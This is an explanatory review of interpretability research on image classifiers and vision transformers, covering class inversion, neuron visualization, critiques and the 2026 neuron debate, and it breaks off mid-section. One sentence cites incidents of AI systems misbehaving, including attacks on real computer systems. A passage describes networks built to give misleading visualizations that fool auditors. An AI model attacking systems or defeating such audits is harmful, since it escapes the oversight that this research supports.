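# Tom Goldstein's interpretability work on vision models: image inversion, feature visualization and parameter saliency

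## The three papers and the methods they built on

An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a label, such as "beagle" or "volcano". A training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until most of the labels are right. Reading the weights afterwards shows almost nothing about what the network has learned from its training photographs, or which part of it fails when it labels a beagle a basset hound. Between 2021 and 2022, Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland and co-authors elsewhere wrote three papers on these two questions.

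Goldstein is a professor of computer science. His students have worked on interpretability, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, and on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to flip a network's decision. He is the last author on all three papers, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher.

*Where do Models go Wrong?* by Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) appeared as a preprint in August 2021 and at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. It introduces parameter saliency, which scores each part of a network by how unusually sensitive the network's error on one image is to that part. *Plug-In Inversion* by Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) appeared as a preprint in January 2022 and at the ICML conference the same year. Its method synthesizes a picture that a network assigns to a chosen class. In December 2022, *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* by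 Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) moved from whole classes to single neurons, synthesizing pictures that excite each one as strongly as possible.

Goldstein also supervised two dissertations that collect much of this work. Ghiasi (2022), *Robustness and Understandability of Deep Models*, combines the two image-synthesis studies with earlier work on adversarial attacks. It also has a chapter on "feature sonification", which applies the technique to speech-recognition networks. Hamid Kazemi's *Interpretability of Deep Models Across different Architectures and Modalities* adds a study of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions. An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes, but a CLIP model accepts any phrase as a target, so Kazemi could synthesize images from people's names. The names of celebrities, especially women, could produce sexual images, and prompts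 about professions and status revealed gender bias. Neither dissertation has a chapter on the parameter saliency paper, whose first author, Roman Levin, was at the University of Washington.

### How the two kinds of network process a picture

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has about 150,000 numbers.

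A convolutional neural network, or CNN, scans this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter might have 27 weights, covering three pixels by three in each of the three colours. The network lays the filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the picture resembles the filter's pattern and small elsewhere. Sliding the filter across the whole picture gives a map of where the pattern occurs. The next layer's filters slide over these maps, so they can respond to combinations of patterns. Early layers mostly pick out colours, edges and textures, while deeper ones respond to parts of objects and then whole objects. A final layer turns the last maps into a probability for each class. For most of the models discussed here, the classes are the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million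 labelled photographs.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They applied the transformer, a design for processing text, to pictures with as few changes as they could. ViT cuts a picture into square patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned projection turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token (768 numbers long in the base-sized model), and the network adds to it a second learned list that marks the patch's position. The network also puts a CLS token, which belongs to no patch, at the front of the sequence.

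All the tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, twelve in the base model. Each block has two parts:

- In the attention layer, every token computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a further list of numbers. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens and gives that token a mixture of their values, in which the best matches count for most. This is the only place where patches exchange information.
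- The feed-forward layer handles each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity (a fixed curve that pushes most negative numbers close to zero) and compresses the result back to 768.

After the last block the network reads its classification off the CLS token alone.

A CNN's design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A ViT has few such assumptions built in. Its position markers initially carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so it has to learn this in training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the lack of built-in assumptions lowers accuracy when data are scarce. Their models scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone without strong safeguards against overfitting. After pre-training on 303 million images, the largest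 one reached 88.55% on ImageNet, level with the best CNN of the day. By 2021, ViTs were a leading kind of image network, but few existing interpretability tools had been designed for them.

### Two older uses of the gradient

All three papers rely on gradients, a tool from calculus. During training, a loss measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 3 if it is 5%. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with other pictures many thousands of times.

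The gradient can also be computed for the pixels, with the weights frozen. It then shows how the output would change if any one pixel changed. A saliency map displays the sizes of these gradient entries as an image, with the brightest pixels being those to which the network's output is most sensitive. Simonyan and colleagues introduced such maps in 2014, and later variants made them sharper and more localized. Levin and colleagues object that these maps can be a poor guide to mistakes, because the most sensitive pixels need not be the ones that triggered the error. Their own method computes the gradient for the weights instead, using a single misclassified picture after training has finished, to find which filters stand out.

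The second use of pixel gradients is to act on them. Start from random noise, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, change every pixel slightly, and repeat:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \epsilon \,\nabla_x \,\mathrm{Loss}(f(x_t), y)$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $f$ is the network, $y$ is the chosen class and $\epsilon$ is a small step size. In the slides for their ICML talk on the method, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues illustrate the loop with a picture to which a network initially assigns a 3% probability of being a bird. The probability rises to 5% after a few steps and continues towards 100%. Raising the probability of a class in this way is called class inversion. When the same procedure is used to raise the value of one neuron inside the network, it is called activation maximization or feature visualization.

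The idea was more than ten years old by then. As Ghiasi and colleagues recount in the transformer paper, Erhan and colleagues used it in 2009 to picture what activates neurons in a network's early layers. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to whole classes in 2014. In 2017 Olah and colleagues extended it to neurons, channels (the maps that single filters produce) and layers throughout a CNN. Their pictures persuaded many people that they could study a network part by part.

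### Why the plain method gives noise

The loop fails on modern networks if it is run exactly as described. The probability of "bird" rises, but the picture still looks like static. Ghiasi and colleagues note that the loop can produce recognizable pictures from very shallow networks trained on small datasets, but not from deep ones.

This happens because the loss rewards a high class score and has no term for looking like a photograph. A picture has about 150,000 adjustable numbers, and the class score is slightly sensitive to almost every one of them, so thousands of tiny changes, each meaningless to the eye, can add up to a very high score. The network was trained only on photographs, so nothing has corrected its responses to the far larger number of pixel grids that are not photographs. Adversarial attacks exploit the same weakness, but they start from a real picture, while inversion starts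 from noise.

So work on inversion has mostly consisted of adding terms to the loss that steer the pixels towards something natural. DeepDream, which Mordvintsev and colleagues published in 2015, has two such terms. The L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared pixel values, discourages extreme colours. Total variation (TV) measures the differences between the picture and copies of itself shifted by one pixel, so it penalises speckle more than smooth areas.

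Both penalties are crude, and researchers have to choose the strength of each. When Ghiasi and colleagues inverted the class "ATM" in a CNN with different strengths of the TV penalty, a weak penalty left the image noisy and a strong one blurred it. The best strengths vary widely with architecture and training data, so a setting that works for one network may not work for another.

DeepInversion, by Yin and colleagues in 2020, keeps both penalties and adds a cleverer one. Many CNNs contain batch normalization, a layer that rescales each filter's output by its mean and variance over the batch of pictures in hand. During training the layer also keeps running averages of these means and variances, and they stay in the finished model. They amount to a crude statistical record of how the filters respond to real photographs. DeepInversion requires the synthetic pictures to match it:

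$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{feat}}(x) = \sum_k \left( \|\mu_k(x) - \hat{\mu}_k\|_2 + \|\sigma_k^2(x) - \hat{\sigma}_k^2\|_2 \right)$$

For each convolutional layer $k$, $\mu_k(x)$ and $\sigma_k^2(x)$ are the mean and variance that the synthetic pictures produce, and the symbols with hats are the stored values. Static produces very different statistics from a photograph, so this term pushes the synthetic pictures away from static without using the original photographs. The resulting pictures have natural-looking colours and textures. Yin and colleagues used them in place of real training data to transfer what one network had learned to another.

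A ViT has no such record to match, because its layer normalization computes a mean and a variance from each token's values and stores neither. The hatted terms in the formula therefore do not exist. Some CNNs lack them too; Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, replaced batch normalization in the CNNs they trained for comparison. For a ViT, that left only DeepDream's two penalties, along with the problem of tuning them. Plug-In Inversion drops the penalties and instead alters the image at random during optimization, for example by shifting its colours. The transformer paper uses several of these alterations but keeps a TV penalty.

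### Interpretability research since 2022

Feature visualization assumes that a single neuron is a meaningful unit to visualize. Many researchers came to doubt this because some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in a CNN called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Ghiasi and colleagues made a similar guess about the parts of a ViT that they could not interpret. If superposition is right, a visualization of one neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which have to be separated first. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In 2023 and afterward,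 much of the field worked on such dictionaries, mostly for language models.

Dictionaries can miss concepts unpredictably, and a person or another model still has to work out what each entry stands for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic therefore produce descriptions in words directly. They train one copy of a language model to describe a list of internal numbers in plain text and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. They judge a description by how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals. When an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the idea that the user's first language was Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions. That led the researchers to faulty training examples,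 in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. The descriptions also contain made-up details. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic advises reading them for recurring themes and confirming the findings by other means, and adds that the method takes too much computation to run over every word of a long transcript.

Some researchers have recently defended the study of single neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata argued, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition, including a case that Cammarata had helped to find. The neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed hopeless to interpret. Cammarata reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata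 calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the essay's figures for language models come from preliminary audits. A companion study from the same company, Goodfire, supports the argument. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons of language models were sparse, concisely describable and predictable. If these findings hold up, the transformer paper's neuron-by-neuron approach is better justified than it seemed in 2023.

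The aims of the work have also shifted. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain a network's mechanisms fully in terms of interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it riskier to judge them by their text alone. Another is a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems, and somebody had to establish the cause afterwards.

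## Plug-In Inversion: synthesizing an image from a class label

Ghiasi and colleagues designed Plug-In Inversion to work on any image classifier with the same settings, without retuning penalties for each network. Its loss is only the cross-entropy for the chosen class. To keep the image from turning into noise, the method alters or restricts it in five ways during optimization.

### The five parts

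Jitter, which DeepDream already used, shifts the image at random by a few pixels before each step. A volcano shifted three pixels to the left is still recognizable, but a pattern of tiny pixel changes that raises the score may no longer do so once it moves. Over many steps, the gradient therefore favours patterns that raise the score even when shifted.

Jitter doesn't control where the object appears. A CNN's filters respond to a pattern wherever it occurs, so pieces of dog anywhere in the image will raise the score for "Border terrier", and in practice most of them scatter towards the edges. Centering prevents this by first optimizing only a small patch in the middle, then surrounding it with random noise and optimizing the larger image, repeating this until the image reaches full size. Important details such as the dog's eye form near the centre, and the rest of the picture forms around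 them.

Zoom sets the overall shape. Optimization begins at a low resolution, which has room for little more than a rough outline, and each enlargement adds finer texture. When Ghiasi and colleagues inverted the class "jay" without zoom, the bird came out split across the edges of the image. DeepInversion used low resolution as a warm-up, but Ghiasi's group found that it helps to keep enlarging the image throughout the run.

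ColorShift changes the colours of the whole image at random:

$$\mathrm{ColorShift}(x) = \sigma x - \mu$$

ColorShift draws a separate $\sigma$ and $\mu$ for each of the three colour channels. It draws $\mu$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and sets $\sigma$ to $e$ raised to a random power in the same range, so $\sigma$ lies between about 0.37 and 2.72. One draw might halve the red channel's contrast, double the blue channel's and darken the green channel. According to Ghiasi and colleagues, nobody had used ColorShift or centering for model inversion before.

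ColorShift makes the penalties unnecessary. With it, changing the strength of the TV penalty no longer made the "ATM" images noisy or blurred, and inversion still worked without the penalty. Random flips, crops, greyscale conversion and milder colour changes all helped less.

Pushing colours away from those of real photographs can help produce a recognizable picture. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that this is because an image can otherwise get a high class score from natural-looking colours and textures alone, even if it shows no clear object. With random colours, the score can rise only if the image contains something more meaningful. Their side-by-side pictures fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

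The last part, ensembling, applies several ColorShifts to copies of the same image and averages the losses, so that no single random shift determines the next update. It seems to matter least, since one or two copies already gave satisfactory images and more copies improved them slightly.

Most of these demonstrations used a ResNet-50, a common CNN, adversarially trained to resist attacks. Such networks are easier to invert than ordinary ones. Ghiasi and colleagues also kept a small TV penalty in many of the demonstrations, so they showed the effect of each part under easier conditions than in the main experiments.

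### A run at 224 pixels

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the algorithm begins with a square of random noise 28 pixels wide and goes through seven stages. Stage 1 enlarges the square to 42 pixels and pads it with fresh noise to 56. Each later stage $s$ enlarges the previous stage's output to $14(2s+1)$ pixels and pads it to $28(s+1)$, so the border is always seven pixels wide. Stage 7 enlarges the image to 210 pixels and pads it to 224.

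After the padding, each stage runs 400 optimization steps:

1. Jitter the image.
2. Make up to 32 copies and give each its own random ColorShift.
3. Run every copy through the network and average the cross-entropy losses for the chosen class.
4. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to the pixels of the underlying image, and change the pixels accordingly.

The fourth step uses Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each pixel. One picture takes 2,800 optimization steps with 32 copies per step, so the network processes 89,600 altered images. ViTs often need fewer copies per step because the copies have to fit in the graphics card's memory.

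Ghiasi and colleagues chose all these settings by experimenting on one ordinary ResNet-50, then inverted dozens of other networks without retuning. These included CNNs, ViTs and MLP networks, which cut the picture into patches as a ViT does but mix them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. The quality varied, but the class "volcano" gave a recognizable picture in every network they show, though the style differed visibly between architectures. The same settings also worked on ViTs fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs.

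### Classifying the images with other networks

The inverted network's own score can't show whether an image resembles its class, because the optimization stops only after that score is high, and an image that looks like static can score high too. A better test is whether other networks recognize the class, since meaningless patterns tuned to one network are less likely to work on others. Ghiasi and colleagues used Plug-In Inversion to make one image for each ImageNet class from a ViT and another set from ResMLP-36, an MLP network. They did the same with DeepDream, then classified all the images with a range of pretrained CNNs, ViTs and MLP networks.

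| Inverted network | Method | Chosen class ranked first | Chosen class in top five | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32 | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 89.5% | 28.17 |
| ViT B-32 | DeepDream | 35.2% | 49.6% | 2.72 |
| ResMLP-36 | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 62.0% | 6.79 |
| ResMLP-36 | DeepDream | 51.3% | 61.3% | 3.27 |

The Inception score, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, comes from running a set of pictures through a CNN from the Inception family:

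$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the list of class probabilities for one picture, $p(y)$ is the average of these lists over the whole set, and KL measures how much two such lists differ. The score is high if the network classifies each picture confidently and the set as a whole covers many classes. Pictures that fell cleanly into 28 equally common classes would score 28, and a set whose pictures the network could not tell apart would score 1. The score does not measure whether a picture shows the requested class, so the accuracy figures are also necessary.

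For the ViT, Plug-In Inversion has a large and consistent advantage. The inverted network classified both sets of images perfectly, and every other network did better on those from Plug-In Inversion. For the ResMLP, most networks also did better on Plug-In Inversion's images, but a few did so much better on DeepDream's that the averages were nearly equal. The method therefore runs on very different architectures without retuning, but it does not beat DeepDream on all of them. The paper doesn't give penalty strengths for the DeepDream runs, so it is hard to tell how much careful tuning would have narrowed the gap on the ViT.

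One picture per class doesn't show how much the results vary between random starts. The judging networks are also not fully independent of the inverted ones, because they were trained on largely the same photographs and may share their quirks. Human viewers would have been a stronger test, but the study had none. A person would certainly notice the unnatural colours. For CNNs with batch normalization, one remedy is to use the output of Plug-In Inversion as the starting image for DeepInversion. In Ghiasi and colleagues' examples, this improves the colours and textures while the object largely keeps its shape.

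### From class labels to text prompts

In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues replaced the class label with a sentence. A CLIP model has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and another that does the same for text. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together. To invert the model, Kazemi and colleagues start from noise and adjust the pixels until the image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the prompt's:

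$$\max_x \; \cos\big(V(A(x)),\, T(p)\big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \beta\,\|x\|_1$$

$V$ and $T$ are the image and text networks, $p$ is the prompt and $A$ is a random alteration. The method keeps ensembling and the gradual rise in resolution, from 64 pixels to 128 and then 224. It replaces ColorShift with milder colour changes, noise, and random rotation, shifting and scaling. It also brings back the penalties, as a TV term and a term for the size of the pixel values, so it is related to Plug-In Inversion but is not the same method applied to a new model.

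The pictures can combine ideas that seldom occur together, such as a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals. They are less reliable about who does what. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, which fits earlier evidence that CLIP treats a sentence partly as an unordered collection of words.

Kazemi and colleagues used the method to look for bias. They made 100 images for "A successful student in university", and a second CLIP model classified 98 of them as "man" rather than "woman". Success may explain little of this result, because the model also classified 97 images as "man" for a person with a low-paying job and 96 for a criminal. The results varied by occupation, with all 100 images for a paediatric nurse classified as "woman" and 99 for a firefighter as "man".

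Some harmless prompts produced images that an automatic filter flagged as sexual, including "A beautiful landscape" in all three attempts. With celebrities' names, the number of flagged images depended on the training data. For nine names, the filter flagged 387 of 900 images from OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are secret. It flagged 228 from a model trained on the public LAION-400M and 128 from one trained on the larger LAION-2B. Kazemi and colleagues infer that OpenAI's data contained a considerable amount of sexual material.

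The gender classifier and the safety filter are both closely related to the CLIP model they are used to evaluate. The gender classifier is another CLIP model and may well have learned the same associations. It agreed with the prompt more than 99% of the time when the prompt named a gender, but it might label an ambiguous figure in a graduation gown "man" because of the same association the study is investigating. The filter is the safety checker from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Rando and colleagues showed in 2022 that it compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of a fixed list of forbidden concepts. If CLIP links an innocent picture with sexual content, the checker may make the same mistake. Kazemi and colleagues don't report checking either tool against human labels, so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the large differences between prompts.

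They caution that people normally use CLIP to compare images with text rather than to generate images, and that an association revealed by inversion need not affect the model's ordinary use.

### Whether such images explain how a network handles photographs

A picture can be recognizable to people and other networks yet poorly reflect how the inverted network processes real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in three ways in *Don't trust your eyes*.

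Geirhos and colleagues began by building networks that deliberately produce misleading visualizations. Suppose one unit in a network's last layer responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. They add a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualization, with 99.49% accuracy. They wire up a new unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is synthetic. Visualizing the new unit produces a doughnut, although on photographs it responds only to feathers. Giving every last-layer unit of the CNN Inception-V1 such a circuit lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

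The trick requires control over the network, so it matters mainly to an outside auditor who cannot trust the developer. But it relies on the network processing photographs and synthetic images along different paths, which could also happen without tampering. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They synthesized images for its last-layer units, each of which represents one class, and recorded which units in earlier layers responded. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats.

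They measured this with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, a synthetic cat and a photograph of a cat produced activations about as different as those from photographs of a cat and a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a visualization doesn't need realistic colours or textures, but the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects.

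The third part of the study is a mathematical argument. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's response to an image $x$. A perfect visualization gives the image with the highest response and perhaps the one with the lowest, along with both values. How well can someone then predict the response to a new image? Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$|f(x) - \hat{f}(x)| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

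Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee an error of less than half the range for neural networks in general. For any network and any rule, there is another network with the same highest and lowest points on which the rule is wrong by at least that much. This is because a function's maximum constrains its other values very little. A unit that responds most strongly to one picture of a cat might respond almost as strongly to every animal, or to nothing else at all. No rule can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a unit's response to a new image is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

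This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but trained networks may behave better than the worst possible function. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using visualization to explore a network and form hypotheses, and other evidence to confirm them.

The theorem covers Plug-In Inversion, which also searches for an image with a very high score. The measurements apply less directly because they concern the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues on a single CNN, and nobody appears to have published the same test for Plug-In Inversion or for a ViT. The 77% accuracy in the classification test does not replace that test, because other networks can assign a picture the same label as the inverted network even when the inverted network processes the picture in an unusual way.

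### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on inversion aims to produce substitute training data when the originals are unavailable, a use for which speed matters most. Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, note that inverting 128 images with a base-sized ViT takes about an hour on a high-end graphics card. Their method saves patches as they are finished and continues with the rest, which makes it up to ten times faster than optimizing every patch throughout. It keeps a weighted TV penalty, so such penalties are still used after Plug-In Inversion, even for ViTs. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning*, save steps by inverting one layer at a time before a short optimization of the whole network. They also store means and standard deviations computed from real images to replace the batch-normalization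 record that a ViT lacks.

In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) compared their method of inverting CLIP with that of Kazemi and colleagues on captions of everyday photographs. Their method improved the Inception score from 4.8 to 9.5 and the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of images differs statistically from real ones, from 140.1 to 72.5. But the older method's images matched their captions better as measured by CLIP itself, scoring 61.4 against 38.6. Optimizing pixels directly, as the older method does, evidently raises the CLIP score more but produces less natural images.

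The most direct test of Plug-In Inversion comes from Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*. Instead of maximizing a score, their method adjusts an image until the responses it causes inside the network have a similar distribution to those caused by real photographs of the class. They compared it with several others, including MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the balance of coarse and fine detail to that of a typical photograph. As a judge they used a CLIP model, which had to pick the right one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

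| Images | Inverted: ViT-L-32 | Inverted: DenseNet121 | Inverted: ConvNeXt-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 65.8% | 70.6% | 65.7% |
| VITAL | 56.0% | 58.7% | 63.5% |
| Plug-In Inversion | 38.5% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| MACO | 17.5% | 9.3% | 7.2% |

Plug-In Inversion does well on the ViT, where CLIP recognized its images more than twice as often as MACO's, but poorly on the two CNNs. The published code does not cover ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022, so Görgün and colleagues had to choose the ensemble size for it themselves. Even so, CLIP recognized only 2% of the ConvNeXt images, which is a weak result for a method meant to work on any classifier. ConvNeXt itself classified all of those images correctly, which again shows that a network's own score is a poor measure of whether an image is recognizable.

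VITAL leads, but it needs real photographs, 50 per class in these experiments, whereas Plug-In Inversion needs only the network and a label. D'Orazio and colleagues also use real images to choose a starting point and steer the optimization. This makes it harder to tell how much of a picture comes from the network and how much from the photographs. VITAL would probably do better than older methods on Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of internal responses, but partly because it optimizes something close to what that comparison measures.

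## What the neurons of vision transformers respond to

Plug-In Inversion shows what raises a network's score for a class. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the same kind of optimization to single neurons in vision transformers.

### Synthesizing a picture for one neuron

A neuron here is one entry in the list of numbers that a layer computes for each patch. A picture with 196 patches gives 196 values for that entry, and the method changes the pixels to make their sum as large as possible:

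$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{k=1}^{8} \Big( \sum_p f_{l,i}\big(a_k(x)\big)_p - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(a_k(x)\big) \Big)$$

Here $f_{l,i}(x)_p$ is the value of entry $i$ in layer $l$ at patch $p$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a light TV penalty. Each $a_k$ is a random alteration of one of eight copies of the picture, redrawn at every step. It shifts the copy by up to 32 pixels, applies ColorShift and adds independent Gaussian noise to each colour value of each pixel. The noise starts strong and shrinks to zero by the end of the 400 steps. A run takes at most 90 seconds on a single graphics card.

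Ghiasi and colleagues then pair the synthetic picture with the ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, and with a map of the neuron's value at each patch. For one neuron in layer 5 of ViT-B16, the base-sized model with 16-pixel patches, the synthetic picture looks like gravel. The photograph that activates it most strongly shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map has high values over the pebbles but not over the lizard. A viewer who saw only the photograph could easily have concluded that the neuron responds to lizards.

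### Readable and unreadable layers

The method fails on the keys, queries and values of the attention layers. Ghiasi and colleagues got fine, repetitive patterns from them, much like those of adversarial attacks, and could not tell early layers from deep ones by their patterns. They got readable pictures when they instead used the feed-forward layer's values just after the nonlinearity, where each patch has 3,072 numbers instead of 768. They made such pictures for 38 models, including several ViT variants with modified attention.

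Their explanation is that a ViT has to store far more than 768 concepts, so each entry of a short list ends up with a mixture, while the longer list has room to keep concepts separate. Some of their failed examples fit this explanation, since pictures made from the inputs of the attention layers were roughly meaningful in early layers, where there may be less to store, and got worse with depth. But this is a hypothesis, and the layers differ in more than their width.

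One other difference could produce the same result. An attention layer uses queries and keys only through their dot products, and applying the same rotation $R$ to both leaves every dot product unchanged:

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q\cdot k$$

So training puts little pressure on any single entry of a key to have its own meaning, however many entries there are. But in the feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity acts on each number separately, so a rotation there would change what the layer computes. This makes single entries more likely to correspond to something recognizable. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made this argument for language models in 2021.

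Sparse autoencoders can help separate the two explanations. If the neurons are unreadable only because there are too few of them, a dictionary with the same number of entries should be just as hard to read. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained dictionaries of several sizes on the ViT inside a large CLIP model. They used a separate image network to score each neuron and dictionary entry by how similar the images that activate it are, with a maximum score of 1. The best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer they examined. With the better of their two types of dictionary, and as many entries as there were original neurons, the best entry scored between 0.82 and 0.86.

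This is evidence that a shortage of entries isn't the whole explanation, but the real contrast is probably smaller than the measured one. The score rescales each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1, so a neuron that takes both positive and negative values gives a middling weight to almost every image. Its score then moves towards the average similarity of unrelated images, however similar its top few images are. The dictionaries also lose information. When the researchers compared sparsity levels, the one they chose preserved about two thirds of the variance in the original numbers.

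In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues relied on human raters instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of an ordinary ViT, a CLIP model and DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels. Raters who did not know which were which judged the autoencoders' features more interpretable than raw neurons throughout the network, and so did 16 people from outside the field. Some features reflect how a ViT divides its input into patches. One responds to L-shaped corners, but not when the corner spans several patches.

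Both studies trained their dictionaries on the residual stream, the list of numbers that represents each token and is updated from block to block. This list is compressed, like the ones Ghiasi and colleagues could not interpret. Neither study settles whether the 3,072 feed-forward neurons also need a dictionary.

### The neuron debate of 2026

Researchers who study language models have been arguing over that kind of neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata disputes the crowding explanation. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts rather than packing unrelated things together. For example, a smaller network had a single neuron for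 many kinds of car where a larger one had several. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the famous neuron for cats and cars responds, on this reading, to a V shape common to both.

Looking only at what activates a neuron can also make it seem more muddled than it is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a language model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

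Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects transformers to pack concepts together in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons, partly because packing them everywhere would cause too much interference. This resembles the split between unreadable and readable layers in the ViT study, though Linsefors discusses transformers in general.

Others are unconvinced. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. inneratom-ai (2026) raises a narrower objection in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, after measuring how many neurons 23 open language models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share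 of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining one prediction may require describing a great many of them.

The new evidence for neurons comes from a CNN and from language models, and it need not carry over to ViTs.

### Where a ViT pools its information

In most layers, the activation maps roughly outline whatever the neuron responds to. Ghiasi and colleagues found this surprising because attention lets every patch use information from every other patch from the first block, and nothing in the design forces a patch token to keep representing its own patch. The outlines disappear in the last block, where a neuron that responds to shopping carts is about equally active across the whole picture.

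They tested what happens in that block by altering ViT-B16 without retraining it:

| Test | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| CLS token withheld until the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| Classifier applied to one patch token, average over patches | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Classifier applied to one patch token, best patch | 80.16% | 95.65% |

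They withheld the CLS token for the first eleven blocks, so the patches attended only to one another. Before the twelfth, they inserted a CLS token computed without any picture, so it held no information about the photograph being classified. One block of attention was then enough for the token to gather most of what the classifier needs.

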